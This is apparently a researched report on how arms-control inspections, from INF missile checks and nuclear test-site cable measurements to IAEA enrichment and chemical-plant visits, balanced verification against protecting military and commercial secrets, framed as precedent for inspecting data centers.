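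The SS-25, a long-range Soviet missile that the treaty permitted, was a harder case. It traveled in a sealed canister much like that of the banned SS-20, so inspectors at bases told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Both sides first measured two missiles of each type to set benchmark readings. On later visits, the inspectors took readings at up to ten points in a plane near the canister and up to four more along its top. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark, they accepted the missile as permitted. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. At each site, the inspectors could also choose one canister for the host to open, regardless of the readings.

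The benchmark gave the Americans a rough map of the neutrons coming from a warhead that the treaty did not limit. The map was far from a warhead design, but satellites could not have supplied it.

Hosts worried about what inspectors could detect with their equipment as well as what they could see. The two governments had to agree in writing before inspectors could bring flashlights and magnetic compasses. Before the Americans could use their neutron detectors, they had to deliver three of them and let the Soviets buy one, which the Soviets could examine for 30 days. A host could reject any device that could do more than the inspection required.

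Inspectors also examined a disassembled SS-20 missile without seeing Soviet crews take it apart. They searched an empty enclosure, then stood outside and watched the fence while the crews took the missile out of its canister and separated the stages. Afterward, the inspectors went back in to measure and weigh the parts. Before destroying a missile, the host country could remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment.

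### Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet Union chose Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, for permanent American monitoring. The machine building plant there had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s. In return, Soviet inspectors went to a Hercules Corporation plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Up to 30 monitors at each plant had to stay outside but could patrol the perimeter and check what came out of the gates, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history. The Americans later stayed on at Votkinsk under START, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

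At Magna, Soviet inspectors could look inside any vehicle large enough to hold an object at least 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters across, except for special explosives transporters, which passed without stopping. If the vehicle carried a missile stage of that size, they could examine and measure it. The plant no longer made Pershing motors, so every large item they measured was one the treaty allowed the United States to build. They learned only what they could see and measure from outside.

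At Votkinsk, the Soviets had to give 30 minutes' notice whenever a missile as large as an SS-20 was about to leave, and the Americans then checked it. This let the Americans count the plant's output of SS-25s, one of the Soviet Union's most modern weapons. In the first round of talks, the Soviets had feared revealing secrets such as the number of permitted missiles, but the arrangement they eventually accepted revealed that number at this plant every month.

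Both hosts restricted what inspectors could learn from the surrounding area. FAS reproduces a letter from an American nurse at Votkinsk, who described 30 people confined to about 2.5 acres. They had to request any trip a day ahead, and the Soviets often refused. When the Soviets agreed, they sent an escort. In Utah, Soviet inspectors spoke to service clubs and went to sports events with American escorts, but could not visit private homes. Each team had direct telephone lines to its embassy, so inspectors could quickly report what they noticed to their government.

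### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

From outside, a railcar carrying an SS-25 looked much like one carrying an SS-20. The missiles had similar first stages and canisters. Their second stages differed in length (3.07 meters for the SS-25 and 2.87 meters for the SS-20), but both were inside the canister.

The treaty let the Americans have eight randomly chosen canisters opened each year. (Glitman remembered three or four, but the official history gives eight.) Random openings would deter large-scale cheating better than small-scale. If a plant shipped 40 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was banned, eight openings would have only a 20% chance of finding it. Checking every missile required a machine that could measure the second stage through the canister.

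Accounts differ on who proposed imaging devices. The official history credits Soviet negotiators, while Coe and Vaynman credit the United States. Glitman recalled half-jokingly suggesting an X-ray machine, and a scientist replying that anything strong enough would cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals. The negotiators wrote the machine into the treaty before it existed, and American engineers then built it and called it CargoScan.

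A cable pulled each railcar slowly past a fixed X-ray source, which sent out a vertical beam about a centimeter wide. Detectors on the far side recorded how much of the beam got through, and a computer assembled the readings into an image. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimeters, so the 20-centimeter difference between the two second stages came to about 28 pixels. This resolution was easily enough to tell the missiles apart but too coarse to show fine detail.

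A full X-ray of the SS-25 would have shown much more than the length of one stage. The 1989 agreement therefore specified which parts of the missile the Americans could see:

- The image ran the length of the SS-25's second stage, 307 centimeters, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other.
- It showed only the top and bottom edges of the stage. A band 139 centimeters high through the middle of the missile stayed out of the picture.
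- The edges were enough to show the four points where the straight sides of the motor casing began to curve. Inspectors could measure the distance between these points and compare it with the known length.

Soviet staff marked the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should turn on and off, and supplied the figures for setting the height of the detectors. They could put shielding around the rest of the missile. They also attached small radiation sensors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them after the scan. If the X-rays had spread too far outside that area, the Americans had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, and start again. Accepted images stayed at the site, and both sides signed two paper copies of each.

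This protection meant work and delays for the host, and the inspectors accepted some loss of certainty. If the scanner broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave without a scan.

### The dispute of March 1990

The Americans finished installing the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the scanner ready. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. When a missile left the plant on March 1, the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed what to do.

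On the evening of March 9 the Soviets said they were taking the railcar away and would send out others without scans. The American commander protested, had photographs taken, and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets then opened. Two more railcars left that day after a manual inspection but no scan. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to how the scanner worked. FAS reports that the changes met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the agreement, and that scanning had begun by the end of the month.

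Lifflander (2015), writing in the Moscow Times, calls this a disagreement over whether the machine was ready, and it may have been only that. But the Soviets were probably not hiding a banned missile, since they were willing to open a canister for the Americans the same day they refused a scan. They objected to the machine and its recordings. People who had never been to Votkinsk could study a tape for years, while an inspector who looked into a canister left with a memory and perhaps a measurement.

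### Counting warheads under START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 limited long-range missiles, which both countries intended to keep. Inspectors could no longer rely on the missiles being eliminated, so they had to confirm how many there were and how many warheads each one carried, at bases that remained on alert.

Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at operating bases for missiles, submarines and bombers and up to eight at places such as storage sites and repair shops. The visiting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had to stop moving missiles and launchers in or out of that site.

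At a missile base, escorts told the inspectors how many missiles the base had and how many warheads were on each. The inspectors picked one missile, counted the covered reentry vehicles on its front end, and compared the count with the number declared for that missile.

Inspecting one randomly chosen missile at a time can detect widespread cheating. If one missile in five carried an undeclared warhead, inspectors making ten random picks in a year would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one missile in twenty carried one, the chance would fall to about 40%, but the host would also have gained much less by cheating.

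The host might say that one of the covered objects was not a warhead. Inspectors could check this with a neutron counter, because the plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists two neutron detectors with a counting time of about 150 seconds, and a weak radioactive source for calibrating them. If the count near the object was no higher than the natural background, the inspectors accepted that it was not nuclear. Because they tested only objects that the host had declared non-nuclear, an honest host revealed nothing about its warheads. The inspectors did not have to prove that the other objects were real warheads, since a host that passed off a dummy as a warhead would only use up its own quota. Proving that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design is much harder and requires an information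 barrier, a device that shows the inspector only a yes or no answer.

### What the hosts gave away

The inspections did not cover the most valuable secrets. Inspectors did not need to know how a warhead worked, how accurately a missile could steer or which city it was aimed at, so the rules never required a host to reveal any of this. Tape measures and the inspectors' other instruments also could not have detected most of this information, such as the targets stored in a missile's computers.

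The hosts revealed the locations of their bases, the number of missiles at each, the number of warheads on the missiles inspectors checked, and the outer dimensions of many weapons. Inspectors could also see how a base handled its missiles, how its escorts organized a visit and how well it maintained its roads and buildings. The American teams were well placed to use such details because the first director of their agency and both of the first commanders at Votkinsk had served as military attachés, whose work includes observing foreign armed forces. To prepare for Soviet observers in the United States, the agency also had a deputy director for counterintelligence, chosen by the head of the FBI.

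The two sides revealed some secrets before any inspector arrived. Late in the negotiations, both delegations learned that their own countries had rockets for tests and other purposes that could look like the banned missiles. Glitman said the people who ran the American programs had apparently not known that a treaty was about to cover missiles of that range. The two sides had to exchange diagrams of these rockets, which he thought were probably highly classified, so that inspectors would not mistake them for violations.

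There is little evidence that these inspections harmed the host. The published accounts of Votkinsk and Magna describe friendships, quarrels about equipment and, according to The Moscow Times, at least half a dozen marriages between American inspectors and the young linguists whom the Soviet Defense Ministry hired to work with them. The official history calls the scanner dispute the one major exception to a smooth first three years at the two plants. There is no well-known public case in which one of these inspections gave away a secret that did the host serious military damage, as there is for the UN inspections in Iraq, where the CIA used the teams for its own purposes.

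This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a successful spy leaves no public record, and a government that discovers one may keep quiet to protect the treaty or its own sources. The official history also went through a long review by the Pentagon and other agencies before publication, which would probably have removed any account of lost secrets. Baker found no known major failure to detect violations under INF, START or New START, but that finding is little help in judging what else the inspectors learned. Better evidence that the hosts could tolerate the exposure is that, after three years of INF inspections, both governments signed START and opened their long-range missile bases, where they had more to lose.

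### Missile sites and the five questions

Satellites could find silos and large bases, but they could not follow every truck, see into a canister or count the warheads under a nose cone, and inspections filled those gaps.

At missile bases, inspectors needed only a few external measurements and a count. At the Votkinsk missile factory, they needed one length inside a closed canister, and the parties could specify in advance, to the centimeter, which part of the missile would show that length.

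Most activity at a missile base goes into keeping missiles ready, so a visitor sees little else. A missile factory holds many more secrets, including designs, tools and unfinished weapons. The parties could keep inspectors out of the factory because everything relevant to the treaty had to leave through the gate.

The information inspectors could learn at these sites varied in how easily a rival could copy it and how long it stayed useful. The position of a truck-mounted missile is out of date once the truck moves. Silos don't move, but satellites had usually found them already. Manufacturing methods would have stayed useful for longer, although a rival would still have needed factories and years of testing to build a missile from them.

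At the bases and at Votkinsk, the state that signed the treaty owned both the weapons and the secrets. Hercules and Martin Marietta were private companies, but their main customer for missiles was the government that was asking them to admit inspectors. They therefore had much less reason to fear losing business to a foreign competitor than a company that sells to the public.

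## What did inspections of nuclear test sites and enrichment plants expose?

Missile inspectors visited bases and factories on an agreed list. Inspectors checking for a secret nuclear test would have to go wherever the ground had shaken, which could be almost anywhere in the country. The first attempt to ban all nuclear tests broke down over how many of these visits the Soviet Union would accept each year.

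### Three inspections or seven

In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". President Kennedy later wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States had reduced its request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10, and that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, while the Soviet Union was again talking about two or three.

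The Americans wanted inspections because seismometers could not always identify an underground nuclear test. An explosion sends out waves much like an earthquake's, so a monitor has to detect the waves and then work out what caused them. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that small explosions are harder to identify because there are more earthquakes and industrial blasts of the same size, more ways to muffle the explosion, and more local conditions that can distort the signal. In 1963 the US government believed the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Inspectors at the site could look for evidence that seismometers miss, such as radioactive traces.

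It is hard to find a technical reason for either seven inspections a year or three. Suppose seismometers recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure) and one was a test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 10% of the time with seven visits and about 4% with three. Starting with the most suspicious tremors would improve the odds, but Washington never showed that it needed seven visits. Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the Crimson thought better seismology had already made the American demand look unwarranted. It is also hard to see which secrets four more visits would have exposed in a country as large as the Soviet Union, unless Moscow expected Washington to choose sites for their intelligence value.

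The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes how Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963 but stopped insisting that a treaty cover every kind of test. The negotiators then left out underground tests. This removed the need for inspections, and they finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their territory closed to inspectors and went on testing underground.

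### A cable beside the bomb

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, again without inspections. The United States used seismometers outside the Soviet Union to estimate the size, or yield, of Soviet tests. Lamb (1988) reports in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that the US State Department considered these estimates accurate to within a factor of two. A 150-kiloton test would produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time, and a 300-kiloton test had a one in 40 chance of producing an estimate within the limit.

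Earlier administrations thought this was good enough, but Reagan's did not. From 1983 it pushed for a more precise method that required access to the test site. The Soviet Union preferred seismology and wanted to discuss a complete ban on testing. In 1987 Moscow suggested trying the methods at each other's test sites, hoping to settle a dispute that had held up ratification of the 1974 treaty. This became the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with one explosion in Nevada on August 17 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14.

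The American method, called CORRTEX, works like this:

1. A crew drills a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb, and lowers an electrical cable to a point below the bomb.
2. Equipment on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the cable's length.
3. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, creating a short circuit. The pulses now turn back at that point, so the cable appears to get shorter.
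4. Analysts use the shrinking length to calculate how far the shock wave had traveled at each moment. A larger explosion drives the wave faster.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives the formula that analysts fit to these distances:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the distance in meters, W is the yield in kilotons, and t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the wave has traveled about 15.1 meters from a 150-kiloton explosion and about 17.1 meters from a 300-kiloton one. Because doubling the yield adds only two meters, an error of one meter in the cable's position would change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

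The second hole therefore had to be very straight, and the Soviets said they couldn't drill one. Troy Wade, a senior official in the US Department of Energy, says in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007) that the Americans didn't believe this until they measured a Soviet hole and found it crooked. The Americans then offered to drill the second hole themselves. Wade expected the offer to end the talks, because both governments already worried about how much the visitors would learn, but the Soviets agreed. American military transport planes flew in a drilling rig and everything its crew needed.

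### What the cable might reveal about the bomb

A nuclear explosion gives off a burst of radio waves called an electromagnetic pulse, and a long cable in the ground picks it up. Lamb warns that a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design and performance. To estimate the yield, the visitors needed only the time the pulse began and the changing length of the cable.

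The visitors could also learn a good deal before the explosion. They had to be at the test site for about ten weeks to watch the drilling and the placing of the bomb, and to examine the outside of the canister that held it. American officials thought this was acceptable for most tests. They worried more about tests of directed-energy weapons, bombs meant to concentrate part of their energy in one direction, because the large, complicated canisters and instruments could reveal the design.

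The two governments did not use chemical analysis of the debris for monitoring, although it is usually the most accurate way to measure a bomb's yield. The analysis can also show how the bomb was built and how well it worked.

American engineers designed the CORRTEX equipment to avoid recording sensitive signals. A National Archives list of files from the experiment includes a memo on "intrusiveness issues" and a preliminary evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". In 1990 the two governments put such a device into the inspection rules of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which finally took effect that December. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library has the rules in its copy of the 1974 treaty. They allowed the visitors to use the cable at any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, on these conditions:

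- The host supplied the device, choosing from models both sides had approved. It sat between the cable and the visitors' recorder and cut off any signal that had nothing to do with the yield. Both sides could test it beforehand, but after everyone left the area only the host could trigger it.
- If the visitors wanted a photograph, the host's staff took it.
- The visitors made two identical copies of the data. The host picked one, and the visitors kept the other and no further data.
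- No more than 35 visitors could work on the measurement at a standard test, or 45 at a more complicated one.

A host that controls the switch could also use it to hide a yield above the limit. The rules forbade this and required equipment in the visitors' recording station to monitor how long the switch interrupted the signal. The monitoring would not have recovered lost data, but it would have made an unusually long interruption hard to explain.

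### What the two explosions showed

The Nevada bomb had an expected yield of about 140 kilotons. According to press reports that Lamb cites, the two American cable measurements gave slightly more than 150 and slightly more than 160, while the seismometers gave about 140. If the true yield was 140 and the cable method was as accurate as officials said, the chance of both readings being that high was about one in 300. The US government, which was promoting its cable method, CORRTEX, nevertheless announced on the day of the second explosion that the experiments had shown it to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The Nevada readings were poor evidence that it was effective, and one carefully prepared test at each site showed little about how it would perform over years of routine use.

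The experiment revealed a good deal that the hosts had agreed to share. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American participant said that his side had never seen Soviet yields before and that the rock samples were its first Soviet geological data. Each government also gave the other yields and geological information for five earlier tests.

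This information reduced the need for later inspections. Seismic estimates of yield are uncertain partly because analysts don't know how the rock at a test site transmits the waves. Lamb cites studies that found that, once analysts corrected for this, seismometers outside the Soviet Union could estimate a yield to within a factor of 1.3. Officials expected the same precision from the cable at Soviet sites. Lamb therefore suggested that a few visits to calibrate the seismometers could bring many of the benefits of routine inspections without keeping dozens of foreigners at the test sites.

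### The rules for inspecting a suspected test

Inspectors under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have to find out whether a nuclear explosion had happened. *On-site inspection*, a page by the CTBTO, the Vienna organization preparing for the treaty to take effect, describes the procedure. A member state could request an inspection, and if the treaty's executive council approved it, the inspected state could not refuse. The team would have to reach the border within six days of the request, because aftershocks fade and some of the telltale radioactive elements decay quickly. It could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

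Since seismometers can't pinpoint every tremor, the team could search up to 1,000 square kilometers. According to FAS, this must be one continuous area, at most 50 kilometers across in any direction. An area that size could easily contain army bases, laboratories and factories unrelated to nuclear testing.

The test-ban treaty limits what inspections expose through rules called managed access. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still achieves the inspection's purpose (CTBTO, 2023). The host may protect sensitive installations and withhold confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors may not take instructions from any government. But the organization shares its findings with every member state, except what it must keep confidential, so more governments would learn from a test-ban inspection than from a US–Soviet one.

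No one has used these rules on a real suspect, because states cannot request an inspection until the treaty is in force. The CTBTO runs exercises instead. EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections* describes the CTBTO's largest up to then, held in Jordan in 2014, in which more than 200 people took part over five weeks with 150 tons of laboratories and equipment. Because Jordan had volunteered and had no bomb to hide, the exercise could test the instruments but could not show how much a reluctant host would declare off limits.

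### What is secret in an enrichment plant

An enrichment plant is more like a commercial data center than any other nuclear site that inspectors visit. It is a civilian business with valuable technology, and its owner could use the same machines for military purposes.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3–5% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. In a centrifuge plant, uranium gas spins inside tall cylinders at high speed. The heavier atoms drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so pipes connect hundreds or thousands of them in a series called a cascade. To make bomb material, an operator could feed enriched gas through the cascade again or change how the pipes connect the machines.

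Inspectors at an enrichment plant need to know how much uranium enters and leaves, how enriched it is, and whether anyone has changed the pipes. They don't need to know what the centrifuges' cylinders are made of, how the bearings work or how fast the machines spin. These details are the main commercial secrets, and leaking them is also dangerous. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. If inspectors from many countries could study the machines closely, the inspections might help to spread nuclear weapons.

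### The Hexapartite rules

In the 1980s the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and other countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise, called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. One of the negotiators recalls in a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory video series that they were looking for a "palatable" approach to enrichment plants. The parties disagreed mainly about the cascade hall, the room where the centrifuges stand. American planners drew up several options for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, each with a different degree of access to the hall.

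The parties settled on limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors did most of their work outside the cascade hall, where they weighed and sampled the uranium going in and coming out. A limited number of times a year, they could ask without warning to enter the hall. The operator had to let them in within two hours, which was enough time to cover a sensitive part but not to undo a rearranged cascade. Inside, inspectors followed an agreed route, looked at the pipes and took measurements.

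### Brazil's panels at Resende

In April 2004 IAEA inspectors arrived at Brazil's new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had put panels in front of the centrifuges and would not let the inspectors see many of the parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil said it had to protect a new commercial design from competitors. According to TerraDaily, the Brazilians said that magnets held the spinning part at both ends so that it touched no axle, and they believed no one else had managed this. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure no one was diverting uranium to a weapons program.

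Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuges came from. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumors that the design came from Urenco, a European enrichment company, or from Pakistan. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, the Wisconsin Project thought Brazil was more likely to be concealing the centrifuges' origin than protecting an invention. Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, in 1996. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cites evidence that he had helped Brazil too. An inspector who recognized a Urenco part would have caused a scandal even if Brazil had never diverted any uranium.

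Inspectors standing in front of the panels could not tell whether Brazil was protecting an invention, a stolen design or a weapons program. Brazilian officials pointed out the IAEA had accepted similar panels at their pilot plant in Aramar. But in 2004 governments were also worried about secret enrichment in Iran, and Brazil's refusal made it easy to compare the two countries.

On October 19, Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not the other components. IAEA technicians returned in mid-November, and the science minister announced that the plant would start before the end of the year. But the agency said it was still assessing how to inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the agency soon accepted an arrangement.

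The settlement made technical sense because inspectors could tell from the pipes and valves whether a cascade had been rearranged to make bomb material, without seeing the most valuable secrets, which were inside the machines. The settlement did not reveal where the design came from, but that was not needed for this check. The IAEA may also have had political reasons to end a public quarrel with a member that was otherwise cooperating, so its agreement is only moderately good evidence that the limited view was enough.

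### Who has to open a plant, and who keeps its secrets

A safeguards protocol published by the UK government (2024) requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its activities to the minimum needed. Such promises help only if the host believes them. Brazil accepted inspectors who were bound to secrecy, but it still kept the panels that hid its centrifuges from them.

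The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in member states without nuclear weapons. The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) quotes it, also allows safeguards on a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members, which include the United States and China, have used this option to offer civilian sites. The IAEA chooses which of these to inspect, and the weapons plants stay closed. The long record of inspections at enrichment plants is therefore little evidence of whether a nuclear-armed state would open a building that houses both civilian and military work.

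### Test sites, enrichment plants and the five questions

| | Nuclear test sites | Enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders see? | Large explosions, from thousands of kilometers away. Small ones are hard to tell from earthquakes and mining blasts. | Large buildings, but not how enriched the uranium inside is. |
| What must an inspector see? | For a declared test, a few milliseconds of data from a cable. For a suspected secret test, up to 1,000 square kilometers of land. | The uranium going in and out, and the pipes between the machines. |
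| What else is in view? | Test preparations, the bomb's canister and its electromagnetic pulse. In a search for a secret test, whatever else is in the area. | The centrifuges, which stand right next to the pipes. |
| How easily can someone copy the secret, and how soon does it go stale? | A recorded pulse is easy to copy, but only experts could learn much from it. It stays sensitive while the weapon is in service. | Drawings are easy to copy, but building the machines takes years. A good design stays useful for decades. |
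| Who owns the secret? | The government that signed the treaty. | The plant's operator, often a company that governments own or control. |

The Resende plant belonged to a Brazilian state company, so the government that negotiated with the IAEA was protecting its own technology. The government could weigh the commercial risk against the diplomatic harm of looking like Iran, and it could delay the plant while it negotiated. A private company has less say in such negotiations and gets less of the diplomatic benefit.

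## What did chemical companies fear from inspectors, and why did they accept them?

The enrichment plant at Resende is state-owned, but most of the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects belong to private firms, which compete with foreign rivals and had no vote on the treaty. Inspections of these chemical plants are the closest precedent for inspecting commercial data centers.

Governments wanted access because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics can make chemical weapons with much the same equipment and ingredients. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment paper on what the treaty would mean for American industry, says that a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink can be turned into mustard agent in one reaction. The United States then had about 20,000 chemical plants, with roughly a third of the world's production capacity, and satellites could not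 show what was in their pipes.

### What a visitor could learn

The basic recipes for most bulk chemicals are public, so companies compete on small improvements. One company may use a better catalyst, add ingredients to the reactor in a different order, or run a step at a slightly lower pressure. Companies also keep their costs, suppliers, customers, capacity and expansion plans private. All of this is usually called confidential business information.

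Companies leave much of this know-how unpatented. An improvement to a known process may not qualify for a patent, a patent tells rivals how the invention works, and some countries do little to enforce patents. A company that relies on secrecy can sue a thief, but it has no claim against a rival that works out the process independently. It also has to prove the theft, and often the first sign is a similar product sold at a price too low to cover the cost of inventing it. The Philadelphia firm Rohm and Haas spent more than five years tracing a stolen formula for latex paint to an Australian competitor.

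Stolen research could be worth a great deal. In the figures the Office of Technology Assessment collected, a new pesticide took an average of ten years and $25 million to develop, and a new drug 12 years and about $194 million. Industry analysts had worked out how an inspector might pick up such secrets during an ordinary visit:

| What an inspector might examine | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
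| Labels and shipping papers | The purity of the raw materials and who supplies them |
| Instrument panels | The exact temperature and pressure of a process |
| Residue in a valve or seal | Other products made with the same equipment |
| Pipework, together with engineering diagrams | How materials flow through the process |
| Plant records | Yields, product mix and customers |

Details that look harmless separately can also reveal secrets when combined. A study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, found that a trained engineer could reconstruct a secret process by combining the data companies already reported to US regulators with other information.

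The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless expected treaty inspections to add only marginally to the risk of espionage. A spy would have to join the inspectorate, get onto the team for the right plant, know what to look for, and find it while escorts watched. Bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier. An inspector might still find valuable information by chance and sell it or accidentally reveal it to colleagues. The best-qualified inspectors were chemical engineers from industry, and some of them would want to return to jobs there.

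### Rehearsals before the treaty

Governments tested the inspections before agreeing to them. A list of documents from the Conference on Disarmament (1990), the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, includes reports on trial inspections from a dozen countries, among them Egypt, India, the Soviet Union and both German states.

The most direct test of industrial espionage took place at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and was tasked with collecting as many trade secrets as he could. By looking around and reading records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. Real inspectors would probably learn less, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, no other duties, and less supervision than his teammates.

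*Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3* describes another part of the Luling trial. Scientists tested whether soil, water and air samples could show what a plant was making, and how far from the building they could collect useful samples. One of the substances they looked for was an intermediate in making the weedkiller Roundup. If such samples are informative enough, inspectors may not need to enter a building, but a competitor could also collect them from across the road.

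In an earlier American trial, the company put sensitive documents in a locked container at the plant, where inspectors could consult them again on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at military sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes six of them from the viewpoint of a technical adviser to the British negotiators. In the early trials, the hosts gave up access only a little at a time. Inspectors who had argued their way into a building and found it empty became more suspicious and demanded more access.

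The British then tried a method called random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the bunkers and asked them to wait while staff covered the sensitive features inside. At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, they divided one building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose 20%. One inspector was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team could not work out what the building was for.

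Cooper also thought that letting inspectors choose the zones freely practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons, but that is too optimistic. If a host hid weapons in one of 40 zones, inspectors who chose eight zones would have only a 20% chance of finding them. If the host needed five zones, the chance that inspectors would choose at least one of them would rise to about 69%. The method is therefore much better at detecting a large operation than a small store.

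### Why the companies helped to write the treaty

American chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas in the First World War, successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam later convinced the industry that military work could badly damage its reputation.

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and opposing the ban would have looked very bad. They also preferred to help shape the treaty rather than receive a finished one from governments. Later, companies could hope that governments would relax export controls on trade with countries that joined.

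In 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including representatives of companies with about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work for a ban on chemical weapons. Afterward, industry experts regularly met the treaty negotiators in Geneva and helped write the procedures for visits to commercial plants. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, thought their involvement would also help build support for the treaty in each country.

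In June 1991 the associations asked for more plants to be open to inspection. The draft treaty concentrated on factories that handled listed chemicals, and most of those factories were in Western countries. The associations proposed random visits to any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, as long as the procedures protected trade secrets. Inspectors would rarely visit a typical plant, and foreign competitors would carry a fairer share of the burden.

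The US government at first favored this idea, but narrowed the rules after realizing that the wider version would bring routine inspectors to some highly sensitive military facilities. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules, to protect their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered many more plants than the earlier draft, but fewer than the industry had suggested. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often talked about trade secrets, but protecting military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the talks.

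The companies supported the treaty, but they expected governments to draft the inspection procedures carefully and follow them exactly. They could have turned against it if the inspections had proved too burdensome. Still, they were willing to open more plants to inspectors than their own government was.

### A routine inspection, step by step

British companies that use Schedule 2 chemicals, which could go into weapons but have some commercial uses, declare each year how much they have made, processed or consumed. The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose which plants to inspect, weighing the risk each plant poses and the time since its last visit. Inspectors visit British Schedule 2 plants about every three or four years, according to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

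The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, or 120 hours at plants in the less sensitive categories. Usually two to four inspectors come, and in Britain officials meet them at the airport to check their identities and equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* explains that a company in the United States can withhold consent, in which case the government asks for a warrant.

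The visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant works, because companies don't declare their manufacturing processes. After a tour, they agree on an inspection plan with the hosts. The inspection itself can then last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at most others.

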